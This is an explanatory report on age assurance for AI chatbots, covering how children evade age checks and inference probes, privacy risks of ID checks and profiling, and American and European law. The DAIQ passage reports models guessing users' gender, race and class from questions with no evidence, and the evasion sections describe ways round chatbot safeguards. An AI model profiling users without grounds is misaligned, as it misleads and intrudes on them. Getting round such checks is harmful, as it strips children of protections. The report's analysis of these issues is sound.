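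Adults who write about school or children can be mistaken for children. A teacher preparing worksheets at four in the afternoon may use ChatGPT for the same topics and at the same hours as a pupil, and OpenAI says it uses both signals. A parent may paste in a child's homework, and a novelist may write in the voice of a 14-year-old. A model that reads the whole conversation can sometimes work out who is speaking, but a classifier that sees only general topics cannot. If the system gave less weight to users' claims to be adults, it would catch more children who lie, but the teacher would find it harder to correct the mistake.

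### Short sessions and shared accounts

A child can also avoid age inference without lying, by asking only short factual questions or by not logging in, which leaves no account history. The Australian restrictions cover only accounts, and a fifth of the children surveyed by eSafety used restricted platforms without an account both before and after the restrictions began. If a chatbot lets people use it without logging in, that version needs child-safe rules from the first message.

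Shared accounts weaken both kinds of method. In the Internet Matters figures, more children had used someone else's login (9%) or device (8%) than someone else's ID (6%). An external check cannot detect a child using a verified family account. Account-level age prediction may also miss the child, because if the child writes only one message in twenty, nearly all of the evidence comes from the topics and times of the parent's messages.

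When a child uses a parent's account, conversation-based inference could detect the child within a single chat. The chatbot should then change the rules for that chat rather than restrict or close the account, since the parent has done nothing wrong and may need it an hour later.

### Leaving for a service that does not check

An age check can't protect a child who uses a different service instead, and this is more common than any single trick in the table. In a BMG Research survey, 53% of British children said they had picked a website, app or game to avoid an age check, either because it had none or because its check was easy to pass. They were mostly looking for games and messaging apps rather than adult content.

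Children can get round a national rule on age checks by using sites that don't check, as they can with pornography. All ten of the most popular pornography services in Britain now check ages, but Ofcom found that 47% of the services children visited did not. Around 90% of the busier sites in its analysis had checks, compared with a quarter or fewer of the least visited. The same could happen with chatbots, with careful checks at a few large companies and none at small companion sites that users can find in seconds with a search engine.

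There is little sign of such a shift so far. eSafety found no significant change in how often Australian children used AI chatbots after the restrictions began, although they used messaging services and online games more often, and more of them used Pinterest. The survey did not measure whether children moved from one chatbot to another, which would matter if a popular chatbot tightened its rules.

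A child can also run an open model at home. Anyone can download models such as Llama and Gemma, and the smaller versions run on an ordinary computer. The developer then sees neither the account nor the conversation. A developer could build an age probe into the software, but whoever controls the computer could remove it. The only remaining protections would be what the model learned in training, which that person could also alter, and any parental controls on the device. For now, running a model at home takes more effort than opening another website, so probably fewer children do it, though the surveys above do not count them.

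### One check or a new estimate with every message

External checks usually happen once. Across 32 services Ofcom examined, the number of completed checks peaked in August 2025 and then declined, probably because services had kept the first result. A child who gets past that one check, or borrows an account that has already passed, may never face another. Repeating the check would help somewhat. Among children who had evaded checks, 34% of those who had used a VPN and 25% of the others said regular rechecks would make them less likely to evade checks again. But requiring a login at each visit won't stop a child who knows the password.

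A chatbot can update its estimate of a user's age with every message, without any effort from the user. A child who claims to be 25 has to keep pretending, and one mention of a detention or a bedtime may reveal the lie. This seems to be an advantage of inferring age from the conversation, whether the system uses the text or the model's activations.

Estimating age afresh in each new chat also gives a child more chances to pass as an adult. If the chatbot suddenly becomes stricter, the child can tell that something gave them away, open a new chat and leave it out. A company can prevent this by carrying the estimate over from one chat to the next, but it would then be slower to detect that a parent has taken over from a child. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they are verified, so its age prediction can't detect a later change of user.

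The advantage is untested for activation probes. The experiments described earlier included no children trying to pass as adults, and one result suggests that a lie might work well. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes on stated ages, all treated as true, and the probe for Llama almost always kept to the stated age as the conversation went on. This training doesn't teach a probe to detect false ages, so it might classify a 13-year-old who opens with "I'm 30" as 30 for the rest of the chat.

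Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT, which used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, is closer to real evasion. But the testers were adults, and the test covered an account-level classifier rather than a probe. To test a probe directly, researchers would ask children, with their parents' consent, to do the same tasks twice, once writing normally and once trying to pass as adults. If the probe identified them as children only when they wrote normally, it would be measuring how they chose to present themselves, and any child with a reason to hide their age could defeat it.

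## What does each method reveal about users?

Making evasion harder often requires a company to collect or keep more information about its users. Each repeated face scan produces another photo, and a company must store an age estimate to use it in later chats. External checks collect documents and images of faces, which can do lasting damage if they leak, but a company can limit these checks to users whose age is in doubt. Inferring age requires no document, but it involves profiling every user, including adults who never ask for anything unsuitable for a child.

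| Method | Data it creates | Who holds the data, and for how long | What a leak could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | Image of the document, usually a selfie, date of birth | Checking firm, for days or years; the chatbot company may keep the date of birth | Name, address, face, document number |
| Facial age estimation | Selfie, estimated age | Checking firm or only the user's phone; seconds are enough | Face, perhaps the service visited |
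| Digital credential | Signed proof of age | User's phone until it expires; the issuer may keep its own records | Identity records at the issuer, perhaps the services visited |
| Age signal | Age band | Phone maker or app store, and each app that asks; usually as long as the account exists | Age band linked to an account |
| Account-level age prediction | Age label | Chatbot company, until it deletes or replaces the label | Which accounts probably belong to children |
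| Estimate from text or activations | Probability that the user is a minor | Chatbot company, for seconds or as long as the account exists | Little beyond the chat itself, if the company discards the estimate |

### When identity documents leak

In October 2025, the chat platform Discord announced that an intruder might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), the intruder broke into the systems of 5CA, an outside customer-service firm, and wanted a ransom. 5CA had the photos because it used them to review appeals about age. The intruder may also have obtained names, email addresses, the last four digits of payment cards and messages to support staff. Together with the photos, these could link a user's real name and face to an anonymous username.

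ChatGPT, Character.AI and Claude also send users who dispute an age decision to outside firms. This keeps the documents away from the chatbot company but moves the risk to the outside firm. Quick deletion, such as Persona's seven-day limit, reduces the number of documents a thief can take at once. A firm that checks 1,000 documents a day would hold about 7,000 at a time under that limit, or 365,000 if it kept them for a year. But an intruder who went unnoticed for five months could copy about 150,000 as they came in.

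Intruders sometimes keep access to a company's systems for months. Hackers had access to IDScan's systems from April to September 2026, according to Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*. IDScan scans customers' licences for entertainment venues, car rental firms and cannabis shops, and stores the scans to compare with later ones. It is not known to check ages for chatbots. IDScan preliminarily estimates that the breach affected 13 to 15 million people, but the hackers offered 153 million licence scans for sale, according to Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*. IDScan has not seen the full collection and did not explain why its figure is lower.

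Kolas (2026), in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, argues that age-check laws create more such targets just as AI systems are becoming able to hack on their own. Another objection concerns who runs the checks. Open Rights Group's *Roblox, Reddit and Discord users compelled to use biometric ID system* notes that two of Persona's funding rounds were led by one of the investment firms of Peter Thiel, who co-founded the surveillance company Palantir. An investment alone doesn't give anyone access to users' selfies. The more practical worry is that several large platforms use Persona, so one breach could affect users of all of them.

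A check that runs entirely on the user's phone largely avoids these problems, because the photo or document never reaches a company.

### What a credential hides and what it leaves visible

In an ordinary online check, the checking firm usually learns which service the user is trying to enter, because it does its work at that moment. A digital credential separates the two steps. Lueks and colleagues list three properties that it needs to protect privacy:

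- **Selective disclosure:** the service learns that the user is over 18, but not the name or date of birth.
- **Issuer unlinkability:** the issuer cannot find out where the user shows the credential. A bank that issued it could not tell that a customer had visited a gambling site.
- **Verifier unlinkability:** services cannot use the proofs to recognise the same person.

Single-use vouchers lack issuer unlinkability. Suppose a government office gives Anna vouchers numbered 501 to 530, and she uses number 507 for a chatbot and 508 for a dating site. The two services cannot tell from the numbers that they share a user. But if either service shares its records with the office, the office can identify Anna. A zero-knowledge proof can prevent this because it contains no number that the office can match to her.

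The European Commission's design for an age-verification app uses both methods. In April 2026, zero-knowledge proofs were ready on Android, but iPhone users were to get vouchers, according to Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission's white label age verification app*. *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns*, by the European civil-liberties network EDRi, objects that the specification recommends zero-knowledge proofs but doesn't require them. An August 2026 revision made them the standard method but kept an ordinary credential as a fallback, so a user's privacy still depends on what the phone and the service support.

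Even a perfect proof of age does not hide all the information surrounding its use. If an issuer creates a credential at 20:01 and a chatbot receives a proof from the same internet address at 20:02, anyone with both logs can guess that they belong to the same user. The browser maker Brave warns in *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification* that an age range combined with the issuer, the site and the user's location may single out a person. Repeated proofs can also reveal more than a single proof. If an app receives "13 to 17" on 3 March and "18 or over" on 4 March, its operator can work out the user's exact date of birth. If users log in to a chatbot with an email address and pay by card, the company already knows who they are, even if the proof is anonymous.

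Techdirt's *Privacy‑Preserving Age Verification Falls Apart On Contact With Reality* (2025) quotes another objection from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, that zero-knowledge proofs do not stop a service from asking for more information than it needs or asking too often. The EFF's Barnett returned to the subject in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets* (2026). AVPA, the trade association of age-check companies, replied that the criticism was about bad design rather than the mathematics, and argued that a well-designed system can keep the issuer from learning where people use a proof.

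AVPA is right about what the mathematics allows, but users cannot easily tell whether the app on their phone follows the good design. EDRi reports that part of the phone code in Denmark's app is proprietary, which prevents a full independent inspection. Lueks and colleagues therefore want the law to require the three properties by name, along with published and reviewed protocols. Someone must still check the user's age before issuing the credential, so the issuer may accumulate the documents instead.

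### An estimate that disappears and a label that stays

How much a chatbot's age estimate reveals about a user depends largely on what the company keeps. For example, a user might ask for help with a history essay and then mention an argument with their stepfather about a curfew.

In the first design, the system calculates an 80% probability that the user is a minor and switches on the rules for children. It deletes the estimate when the chat ends, so someone who stole the account database would find no age label. But if the company has saved the chat, the thief could run a classifier on it and get much the same estimate. Deleting the estimate therefore protects the user fully only if the company doesn't keep the chat.

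A company that uses an activation probe must also delete the activations, because someone could later try to infer other traits from them. The activations contain thousands of numbers per token, while the age estimate is a single number.

The first design leaves the next chat without protection until new clues appear, and it leaves an adult who later complains with no record to dispute. The company can still do some auditing without a file on each user by counting how often the rules switched on.

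In the second design, the company saves "under 18" with the account, next to the user's email address and payment details. When the user returns the next day, the rules for children apply from the first message. The user can see the label and contest it, but employees, courts and hackers may also be able to see it. In the earlier example of a million users, 10% of them minors, the system would label about 146,000 accounts, and 62% of those would belong to minors. If someone stole the labels along with the email addresses, anyone who wanted to exploit children could use them as a list of likely targets.

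A company could reduce this risk by storing only which rules apply and when that entry expires. It would not need to keep the probability or the clues, such as the curfew.

### Reading more than age

A company that has built an age probe could estimate other traits with little extra work. Chen and colleagues used the same model and training procedure for gender, education and socioeconomic status, changing the conversation labels and the appended sentence to suit each trait. On role-played conversations, the best probes were right 96% of the time for education and 97% for socioeconomic status. With suitable labelled chats, a company could try the same for religion, depression or sexual orientation.

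A language model that judges text needs even less preparation, because the company only has to change the question. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models 212 questions that contained no evidence about the writer, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and then asked for the writer's likely gender, race, social class, education and the type of area where they lived. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. The guesses were mostly male, white, wealthy, urban and well educated.

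The study shows that a company could easily fill its records with false profiles of its users. The researchers asked the models to guess, so the study doesn't show that chatbots routinely build such profiles. Instructing the models to abstain when they lacked evidence greatly reduced the guessing.

External checks can expand in the same way. Lueks and colleagues warn that a tool for proving age could also check nationality, gender or residence status. EDRi reports that Belgium is considering systems that would require people to give their legal identity before using social media, and Austria is considering the same for video platforms.

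### How people reacted to seeing their profile

Five of the 19 participants in the dashboard study by Chen and colleagues said it was uncomfortable to see the chatbot's estimates of them. One disliked the thought that "AI is analyzing who I am behind the screen". Seven participants worried about privacy, and three of those feared that companies would use the information for targeted advertising.

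Some participants still preferred to see the estimates. "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it," one said. Another pointed out that without the display, users would not know how much the chatbot had inferred. On average, participants rated their wish to see the estimates at 6.1 out of 7. Most were students or researchers and none were children, so other users might react differently.

Larger surveys suggest people dislike hidden profiling. In the 2024 Australian study that Lueks and colleagues cite, only about 16% of adults were comfortable with technology that tracks online activity to estimate age. Teenagers in the study also found covert monitoring invasive and said it would undermine their trust in platforms. But the question was about tracking over time, and people might object less to an estimate that a chatbot discards after each conversation.

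### Notice, correction and appeal

Participants who disagreed with the dashboard could click an arrow to change what the chatbot assumed about them. A child-protection system can't offer this control for age, because a child could set it to "adult". It has to require evidence from users who dispute its estimate, and that evidence may be more sensitive than the estimate.

OpenAI shows users their age category in the account settings but doesn't let them edit it. It sends users who dispute the category to Persona. Its help page doesn't mention any way to find out which signals affected a particular account.

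Verification ends the predictions, so some users can avoid the profiling by giving Persona a selfie or a document. Adults who are correctly classified don't get this option in the settings and have to object by email.

Discord now uses a similar arrangement. In the Russian-language article *Возраст в Discord теперь определяет алгоритм*, Antipov (2026) describes an algorithm that estimates a user's age from account age, payments and activity, and reports that users who dispute the result must show a document. Most people therefore never have to show one, but those whose age the algorithm gets wrong do.

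A user who appeals could instead present a credential that reveals only that they are over 18, or a staff member could review the conversation. A review would help an adult without identity documents, such as a tutor mistaken for a child after quoting a pupil, but it would also let a stranger read chats that may be more private than a passport.

### Privacy objections and the child-safety case

Apart from the risk of leaks, the civil-liberties objection to identity checks is that people may avoid asking about an illness, their sexuality or a violent partner if they think someone could connect the question to their name. Behavioural profiling gives companies a reason to collect more data and keep it longer. Lueks and colleagues add that profiling may lead services to require accounts where people could previously remain anonymous.

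Those who put child safety first point out that chatbot companies already process what users write. When Common Sense Media's testers told ChatGPT they were 13, it used that information in its answers but did not switch on the teen protections. Leaving them off did not give the testers any more privacy. Identifying children can even improve their privacy if the company then collects less about them or stops showing them ads, as OpenAI does in its teen version.

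This argument is strong for an estimate that uses only the current conversation, but weaker when a company brings in new data. According to Lueks and colleagues, the Australian government's trial also considered inference from electoral enrolment, school year and email history, data that a chatbot company would not normally have.

Public opinion partly supports both positions. In surveys in Australia in 2021 and Britain in 2023, 78% of adults supported age checks for pornography, but fewer than 5% of Australian adults fully trusted platforms to store their information securely.

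### What European data-protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits both kinds of method. A company may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose (data minimisation) and may not freely reuse data it collected for another purpose (purpose limitation). Lueks and colleagues conclude that requiring documents for every online service would usually be disproportionate, but that adult content can justify stronger checks. In their view, pseudonymous age tokens, which do not name the user, and local or one-off age estimates fit the law better than central databases of identity documents.

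Purpose limitation matters most for a stored label, which a company could easily reuse for advertising or to decide which products to offer. The EU's Digital Services Act also bans online platforms from using profiling to target advertising at users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors.

The GDPR does not ban profiling children outright. Its recitals, explanatory passages that guide courts but do not bind them, call for special protection when companies use children's data for marketing or to build user profiles. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, and a recital adds that such decisions should not be made about children. Guidance from European data-protection authorities allows exceptions, for example to protect a child's welfare.

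Closing someone's account is more likely to count as a serious effect than simplifying an answer. Where Article 22 allows an automated decision because of a contract or the user's consent, the user can still demand human review. An appeal consisting only of another automated face scan might therefore not be enough.

The law also creates a circular problem for services that rely on consent. They need a parent's permission for a younger child, so they must find out a user's age before they know whose consent they need. Lueks and colleagues point out that the firm running the age check has the same problem, since it must process the child's data to learn that the user is a child.

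## What do American laws demand of chatbots?

Most American rules on children's use of chatbots come from the states, because Congress has not passed a chatbot law. By July 2026, twelve states had some form of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. California, New York and Colorado require companies to find out something about a user's age, and the main duties in their laws take effect in 2027. An older federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), protects the personal data of children under 13.

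| Law | Chatbots covered | What triggers the duties | Would an estimate from the chat or the activations be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Companion chatbots | The company knows the user is a minor | The law requires no estimate, but one might count as knowledge |
| California SB 1119, main duties from July 2027 | Companion chatbots, probably including some general assistants | Any user, unless everyone gets the child protections | Possibly, where the company cannot get an age signal |
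| New York S9051B, from January 2027 | Companion chatbots with any of 12 barred features | Any user the company has not found to be an adult | Depends on rules still to come |
| Colorado HB 26-1263, from January 2027 | Public services that mainly simulate conversation | A user has or opens an account | Probably, if the method is commercially reasonable |
| COPPA (federal) | Services aimed at children, or that know a user is under 13 | Collecting the child's personal data | The law requires no estimate, but one might trigger the duties |

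### California stops relying on what a company knows

SB 243 protects minors only if the company knows that they are minors. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), the company must tell these users that they are talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content. A company that never tries to find out a user's age avoids all three duties, so a good age classifier only adds to its obligations.

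SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, removes this incentive. Under the final text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company can either apply the child protections to everyone or determine each user's age. It determines age using the signal from the phone or computer if there is one, and otherwise using the standard in California's social media law.

The law covers chatbots that can meet "a user's social needs" and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots, because the definition depends on what a system can do rather than how the company markets it.

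A company that lets children use its chatbot must turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over. It must also turn off push notifications and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The company must take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour, including simulated romantic interest, excessive flattery and claims to be conscious.

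The second option would still involve age checks for some adults. If a company protects everyone, the two-hour limit applies to adults too, and the company may lift it only with "actual knowledge" that the user is not a child. An estimate that someone is probably 30 is unlikely to meet that test. An adult who wants more than two hours would need to send an adult age signal or prove their age some other way.

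A company that excludes children has much less to do. It must determine users' ages and publish its method. If Claude counts as a companion chatbot, Anthropic would have these duties, and asking users to tick a box affirming that they are adults would not be enough under California's proposed standard.

SB 1119 deletes the three duties in SB 243 when it takes effect in January 2027, but its own duties towards children don't start until July. As worded, the operator of a companion chatbot in California will have no duty under either law during those six months to remind a known minor to take a break or to keep sexual content from them. The requirement to have a protocol for conversations about suicide continues throughout, for users of all ages.

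### When the chat contradicts the phone

From January 2027, California will require operating systems to ask for the age of a device's main user at account setup and pass one of four age bands to apps: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. On devices already in use, operating systems must offer the question before July. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reprints the law as amended in September. App developers must request the signal when a user downloads and launches their app. The law treats developers who receive the signal as having actual knowledge of the user's age band, even if they ignore it.

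An adult or parent types in the answer, and the law does not require anyone to check it. California's proposed social media rules reject a user's own statement of age as unreliable but accept this signal. The difference is that a parent usually sets up a young child's phone, whereas children fill in sign-up forms themselves.

Because the signal can be wrong, the law requires a developer that has "internal clear and convincing information" that the user is a different age to use that information instead. The law's examples are ages given by account holders, such as the birthday a parent enters when adding a child to a family account. But the list is open-ended, so evidence from a conversation might qualify.

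An estimate from one conversation probably would not be "clear and convincing", a term American courts generally use for a standard well above "more likely than not". Suppose 2% of users whose phones report that they are adults are really children. A classifier with the error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured would flag about 18 of the 20 children in every 1,000 such users, but also about 61 of the 980 adults. Only 23% of the flagged users would be children.

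Several weeks of homework questions and the statement "I'm 13" would be much stronger evidence. In Common Sense Media's test, ChatGPT acknowledged that statement but left the adult settings on. If an app did the same under the new law, the company might have to explain why a direct statement of age, which its chatbot had used in an answer, was not clear and convincing.

The law also does not make developers liable when someone other than the main user uses a shared device. This seems fair to a company that has no way of noticing, but it means the law does not cover a common way children get past age checks.

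### What would count as "reasonably determined"?

When a company cannot determine a user's age from the signal, for example because someone opens the chatbot in a browser for the first time, SB 1119 applies the standard in SB 976, California's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds. That law requires a company to have "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor. In May 2026, the state's attorney general proposed rules that explain what this means. The California Department of Justice's status page, *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026), lists the rules as still under review.

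The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains that, under the draft regulations, a method must be reasonably effective at identifying users under 18, give consistent results, and allow tests that measure its accuracy. The draft lists acceptable methods only as examples. Jones Day's *California Attorney General Publishes Proposed Regulations Implementing Social Media Addiction Law* (2026) reports that these include "biological or behavioral signals", so the draft does not rule out in advance an estimate from text or activations.

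Several clauses would still make it hard for a company to rely on such an estimate alone:

- **No evidence does not mean adult.** A company may not treat an inconclusive result as proof that the user is an adult. Zhang and colleagues' system returns "adult" when it finds no evidence, which would break this rule. A new user who asks how many kilometres are in a mile would need another check or the child protections.
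- **Results must be consistent.** The same system's accuracy varied widely between runs on a few difficult dialogues but was steady on the full test, so the choice of test would matter a great deal.
- **Known bias needs a remedy.** A company must act on known differences in error rates between groups. For conversation-based inference hardly anyone has measured them, and a rule about known differences gives companies little reason to start.

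The draft treats evidence that a user is a child differently. A company's decision has to be reasonable in light of everything it knows about the user, including data it uses for marketing and "inferential data that indicates that a user may be a minor". If such information turns up later, the company must investigate and decide in good faith whether to change its decision. If a classifier flagged a verified adult's account as a child's, the company would therefore have to investigate. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the user has verified it, so its classifier would not flag such accounts.

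The California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) also requires a public report with figures on how well the method identifies minors. None of the large chatbot companies publishes such figures now. The draft sets no minimum accuracy and does not ask for the share of adults wrongly treated as minors. Adults instead get a right of appeal and a written explanation. A company may not make a government document the only way to prove age.

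The penalties in SB 1119 are similarly one-sided. A negligent violation carries a penalty of up to $5,000 per affected child and an intentional one up to $15,000, but there is no penalty for restricting an adult by mistake. If a court found negligence in all 9,600 missed children in the earlier example of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $48 million. A reasonable method will miss some children without any negligence, but a company that wants to avoid a dispute over negligence has good reason to set a low threshold for treating users as children and accept more complaints from adults.

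### New York bars features until the age is known

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S9051B on 28 October 2026. It bars 12 kinds of chatbot feature for minors. LaCasse's examples include chatbots that pretend to be human, encourage self-harm or have lewd conversations with children. Hochul said that chatbots could no longer keep sensitive information about a minor's health. Penalties go up to $25,000 per violation.

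The law defines a "covered minor" as a user whom the company actually knows to be a minor, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. But a company may offer the barred features only after it has used a permitted method to determine that the user is not a covered minor, so it must withhold them from unchecked users as well as from known minors. Without this requirement, the definition would reward companies for not knowing users' ages, as SB 243 does.

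The attorney general has not yet decided which methods of checking age are acceptable. Until then, a company may take a user's word that they are a minor and switch off the barred features, but it needs other evidence before switching them on for a user who claims to be an adult. This fits users' incentives, since few adults would pretend to be children in order to lose features. A company must also offer more than one method, at least one of which doesn't require a government document.

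The coming chatbot rules will determine whether an estimate from the conversation could unlock the features. New York's rules for social media feeds accept age inference as a category, which suggests that the attorney general is open to it, but the chatbot rules may differ.

LaCasse reports that companies must also delete all data on a user's age after verification. If this covers only the evidence, such as a selfie, a company can keep a record that the user has passed. If it also covers the result, the company would have to check again at each visit and could not store an estimate built up over many conversations.

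Critics disagree with legislators about how clear the law is. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a privacy think tank, told LaCasse that it is "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026) objected that an earlier version would have covered educational and research tools. It also argued that the age-check mandate contradicted the rest of the bill. This second complaint has some basis, because the definition of a minor depends on what the company knows, while the ban on features does not. But if the legislature had dropped the checks, companies could have avoided the law by never asking anyone's age.

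### Colorado asks for an estimate

Colorado's law is the most open to age inference because it requires an estimate of age. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, describes a duty to use "commercially reasonable methods or generally accepted methods" to estimate the age of anyone who has or opens an account. The law covers AI systems that are open to the public and mainly simulate human conversation. This definition is broader than California's, which requires that a chatbot be able to sustain a relationship.

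According to the fiscal note, Colorado General Assembly (2026), an estimate of a user's age range is enough. Once the estimate identifies a minor, the company must disclose that the user is interacting with an AI, among other duties. The duty to estimate applies to accounts, so it seems to leave out a child who uses a chatbot without logging in. Account-level age prediction suits this law well once an account has some history, but a company would need another method or a cautious default for new accounts.

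The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules on 11 August and invited comments. Eichen and Leong expect that largely the same estimation techniques will satisfy both Colorado and California. FPF (2026) had called in July for flexible age-estimation rules that work across states. The wording of the law itself may be harder for activation probes to satisfy. Nobody is known to use them to estimate users' ages, so they are not "generally accepted", and a company would have to argue that an untested method is commercially reasonable.

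### A maximum error rate for each age

Of these sets of rules, only the final rules under New York's SAFE for Kids Act set a numerical limit on acceptable error, and the Act was written to restrict personalised social media feeds, not chatbots. The rules take effect on 25 January 2027. They apply when users spend at least 20% of their time on a platform in such feeds, according to ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026).

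Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* lists the largest share of minors that a method may mistake for adults. The last column below shows how many minors of each age a tester would have to check without error to be 95% confident that the true error rate is within the limit.

| Age | Maximum share classed as adults | Error-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
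| 0–7 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 8–13 | 1% | 299 |
| 14–15 | 2% | 149 |
| 16 | 8% | 36 |
| 17 | 15% | 19 |

Limits that rise with age make sense because a 17-year-old is harder to tell from an adult than an 8-year-old is, and is usually harmed less by being mistaken for one.

Good facial estimation can meet the limit for 17-year-olds. With a pass mark of 25, four of the five algorithms in the earlier comparison let through fewer than 7% of them. EFF (2025) cites NIST for false positive rates above 40% at this age and concludes that the algorithms "are simply not very accurate". Both figures can be right, because a rate above 40% is plausible with a pass mark of 18, and most of the difference comes from raising the mark to 25.

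Inference looks worse under the New York limits. OpenAI's system reportedly classed about 12% of minors as adults. If those minors were spread evenly from age 13 to 17, the limits would allow an average of 5.6%. A rate of 12% could comply only if at least 57% of the minors were 17. The system of Zhang and colleagues missed 9.6% of minors in invented dialogues, which would also be too many if their ages were evenly spread. Neither OpenAI nor Zhang and colleagues have published results for each year of age, which the rules would require.

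The error limits leave out refusals, failures and inconclusive results, so a classifier could meet them by answering only when it is confident. If it returns "inconclusive" for 600 of 1,000 17-year-olds and classes 60 of the other 400 as adults, its error rate under the rules is 15%, exactly at the limit. This is safe for children as long as the inconclusive cases stay restricted, but it may leave many adults without access. The annual certification also measures inconclusive results and adults mistaken for minors, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. KGI (2025), a Georgetown University institute, had urged the state to balance accuracy against availability because some methods have high error rates.

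A method must also detect at least 98% of attempts to get around it. For a face scan, testers can hold up photos and masks and count the failures. Nobody has run the equivalent test for conversations, in which children would pretend to be adults. The limit for the youngest children is also hard to test, because a tester would need nearly 3,000 children under 8, many of whom cannot yet type.

### When an estimate becomes knowledge

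COPPA requires a company to get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal data from a child under 13. It covers services aimed at children, and other services once the company has actual knowledge that a user is under 13. Most general chatbots are in the second group, so whether the law applies depends on what the company knows.

Such a company may build a probe to estimate users' ages and protect children, and find a 90% probability that a user is under 13. If that estimate counts as actual knowledge, the company has already collected a child's data without consent, since the conversation itself is the data. A competitor that never estimated its users' ages does not have this problem. *California's Year-End Privacy Wave* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, similarly warns that learning a user's age from an age signal can have "a cascading effect" on duties under COPPA, state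 privacy laws and design codes for children.

Whether a company knows a user's age depends on what exactly it has. Activations that nobody reads are hardly knowledge in any ordinary sense, although they may contain all the information a probe would need. A probability that software calculates and deletes is harder to judge. A stored "under 13" label that the company uses to choose the child's settings looks much more like knowledge, because the company has acted on it. A user's own statement, "I'm 11", is stronger still. The law sets no percentage at which a probability becomes knowledge, so these are judgements of degree that a company cannot settle by improving its classifier.

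A cautious company might train its classifier to return only "minor" or "adult". It would then protect a 10-year-old as a minor without separately estimating that the child is under 13. But a 10-year-old needs different answers from a 16-year-old, and this classifier would not distinguish them. It would be better to treat a strong estimate of "under 13" as a reason to pause data collection and ask for a parent, though this would annoy adults and teenagers misclassified as under 13.

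From 2027, developers must request California's age signal, which will be "under 13" for children whose parents entered the right birthday. State law treats receiving this signal as actual knowledge of the child's age. A federal court would have to decide whether COPPA does too, but a company that has received the signal will find it difficult to deny knowing. The knowledge problem will then remain mainly for browsers, wrong signals and operating systems the law doesn't cover, such as those whose licences let anyone copy and modify them.

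### Legislators, critics and the Constitution

Legislators have mostly cited particular deaths to argue for these laws. At the signing in New York, Hochul read from a letter by the mother of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, said that regulation was needed to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The three legislators who wrote California's bill called it necessary to keep children safe, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office.

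Ambrose agrees that such deaths show a need for rules and supports measures on conversations about suicide. But Ambrose advises against time limits, bans on targeted advertising and rules against sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of flattering its users), and SB 1119 contains versions of all three. Ambrose also warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of laws that is costly to follow and still fails to protect children.

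The two sides are closer on age than they appear. California's signal resembles the "child flag" that Ambrose proposes, in that a parent sets it once and every app receives it. But California makes the age question compulsory, sends a signal for adults as well, and adds further checks where no signal exists. An optional flag would spare adults these checks, but it relies on parents to switch it on, and the stories behind these laws are largely about parents who did not know what their child was telling a chatbot.

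Ambrose sees some merit in the CHATBOT Act, a federal bill that Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026. It would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. By August, there were several competing bills in Congress, but in late October LaCasse still described the states as acting in place of the federal government.

Trade associations for technology companies object to the checks themselves. CCIA (2026) argues that California's proposed rules would push users to share identity documents or biometric data and would put smaller companies at a disadvantage. California estimates that age assurance would cost the companies with the most users an average of $82,707 in the first year, which is trivial for OpenAI but not for a small start-up. NetChoice points out that Yoti and other firms praising New York's rules earn money from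 the checks those rules require. The privacy organisation EPIC takes a middle position. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), it asks that companies use data they already hold before they request more, which favours inference as a first step.

Opponents argue that age checks unconstitutionally burden adults' right to speak and read lawful material, including anonymously. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify age. It applied a moderately strict test, reasoning that states may keep such material from minors and that the burden on adults was incidental. That reasoning applies fairly well to a chatbot's sexual role-play, but much less well to homework help or a question about contraception, because minors themselves have a right to most of that speech.

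In a challenge to SB 976, California's social media law, a federal appeals court left most of the law in place in September 2025 but declined to rule on its age checks because they had not yet taken effect. That reason for waiting will disappear once the rules are final, and SB 1119 uses the same standard.

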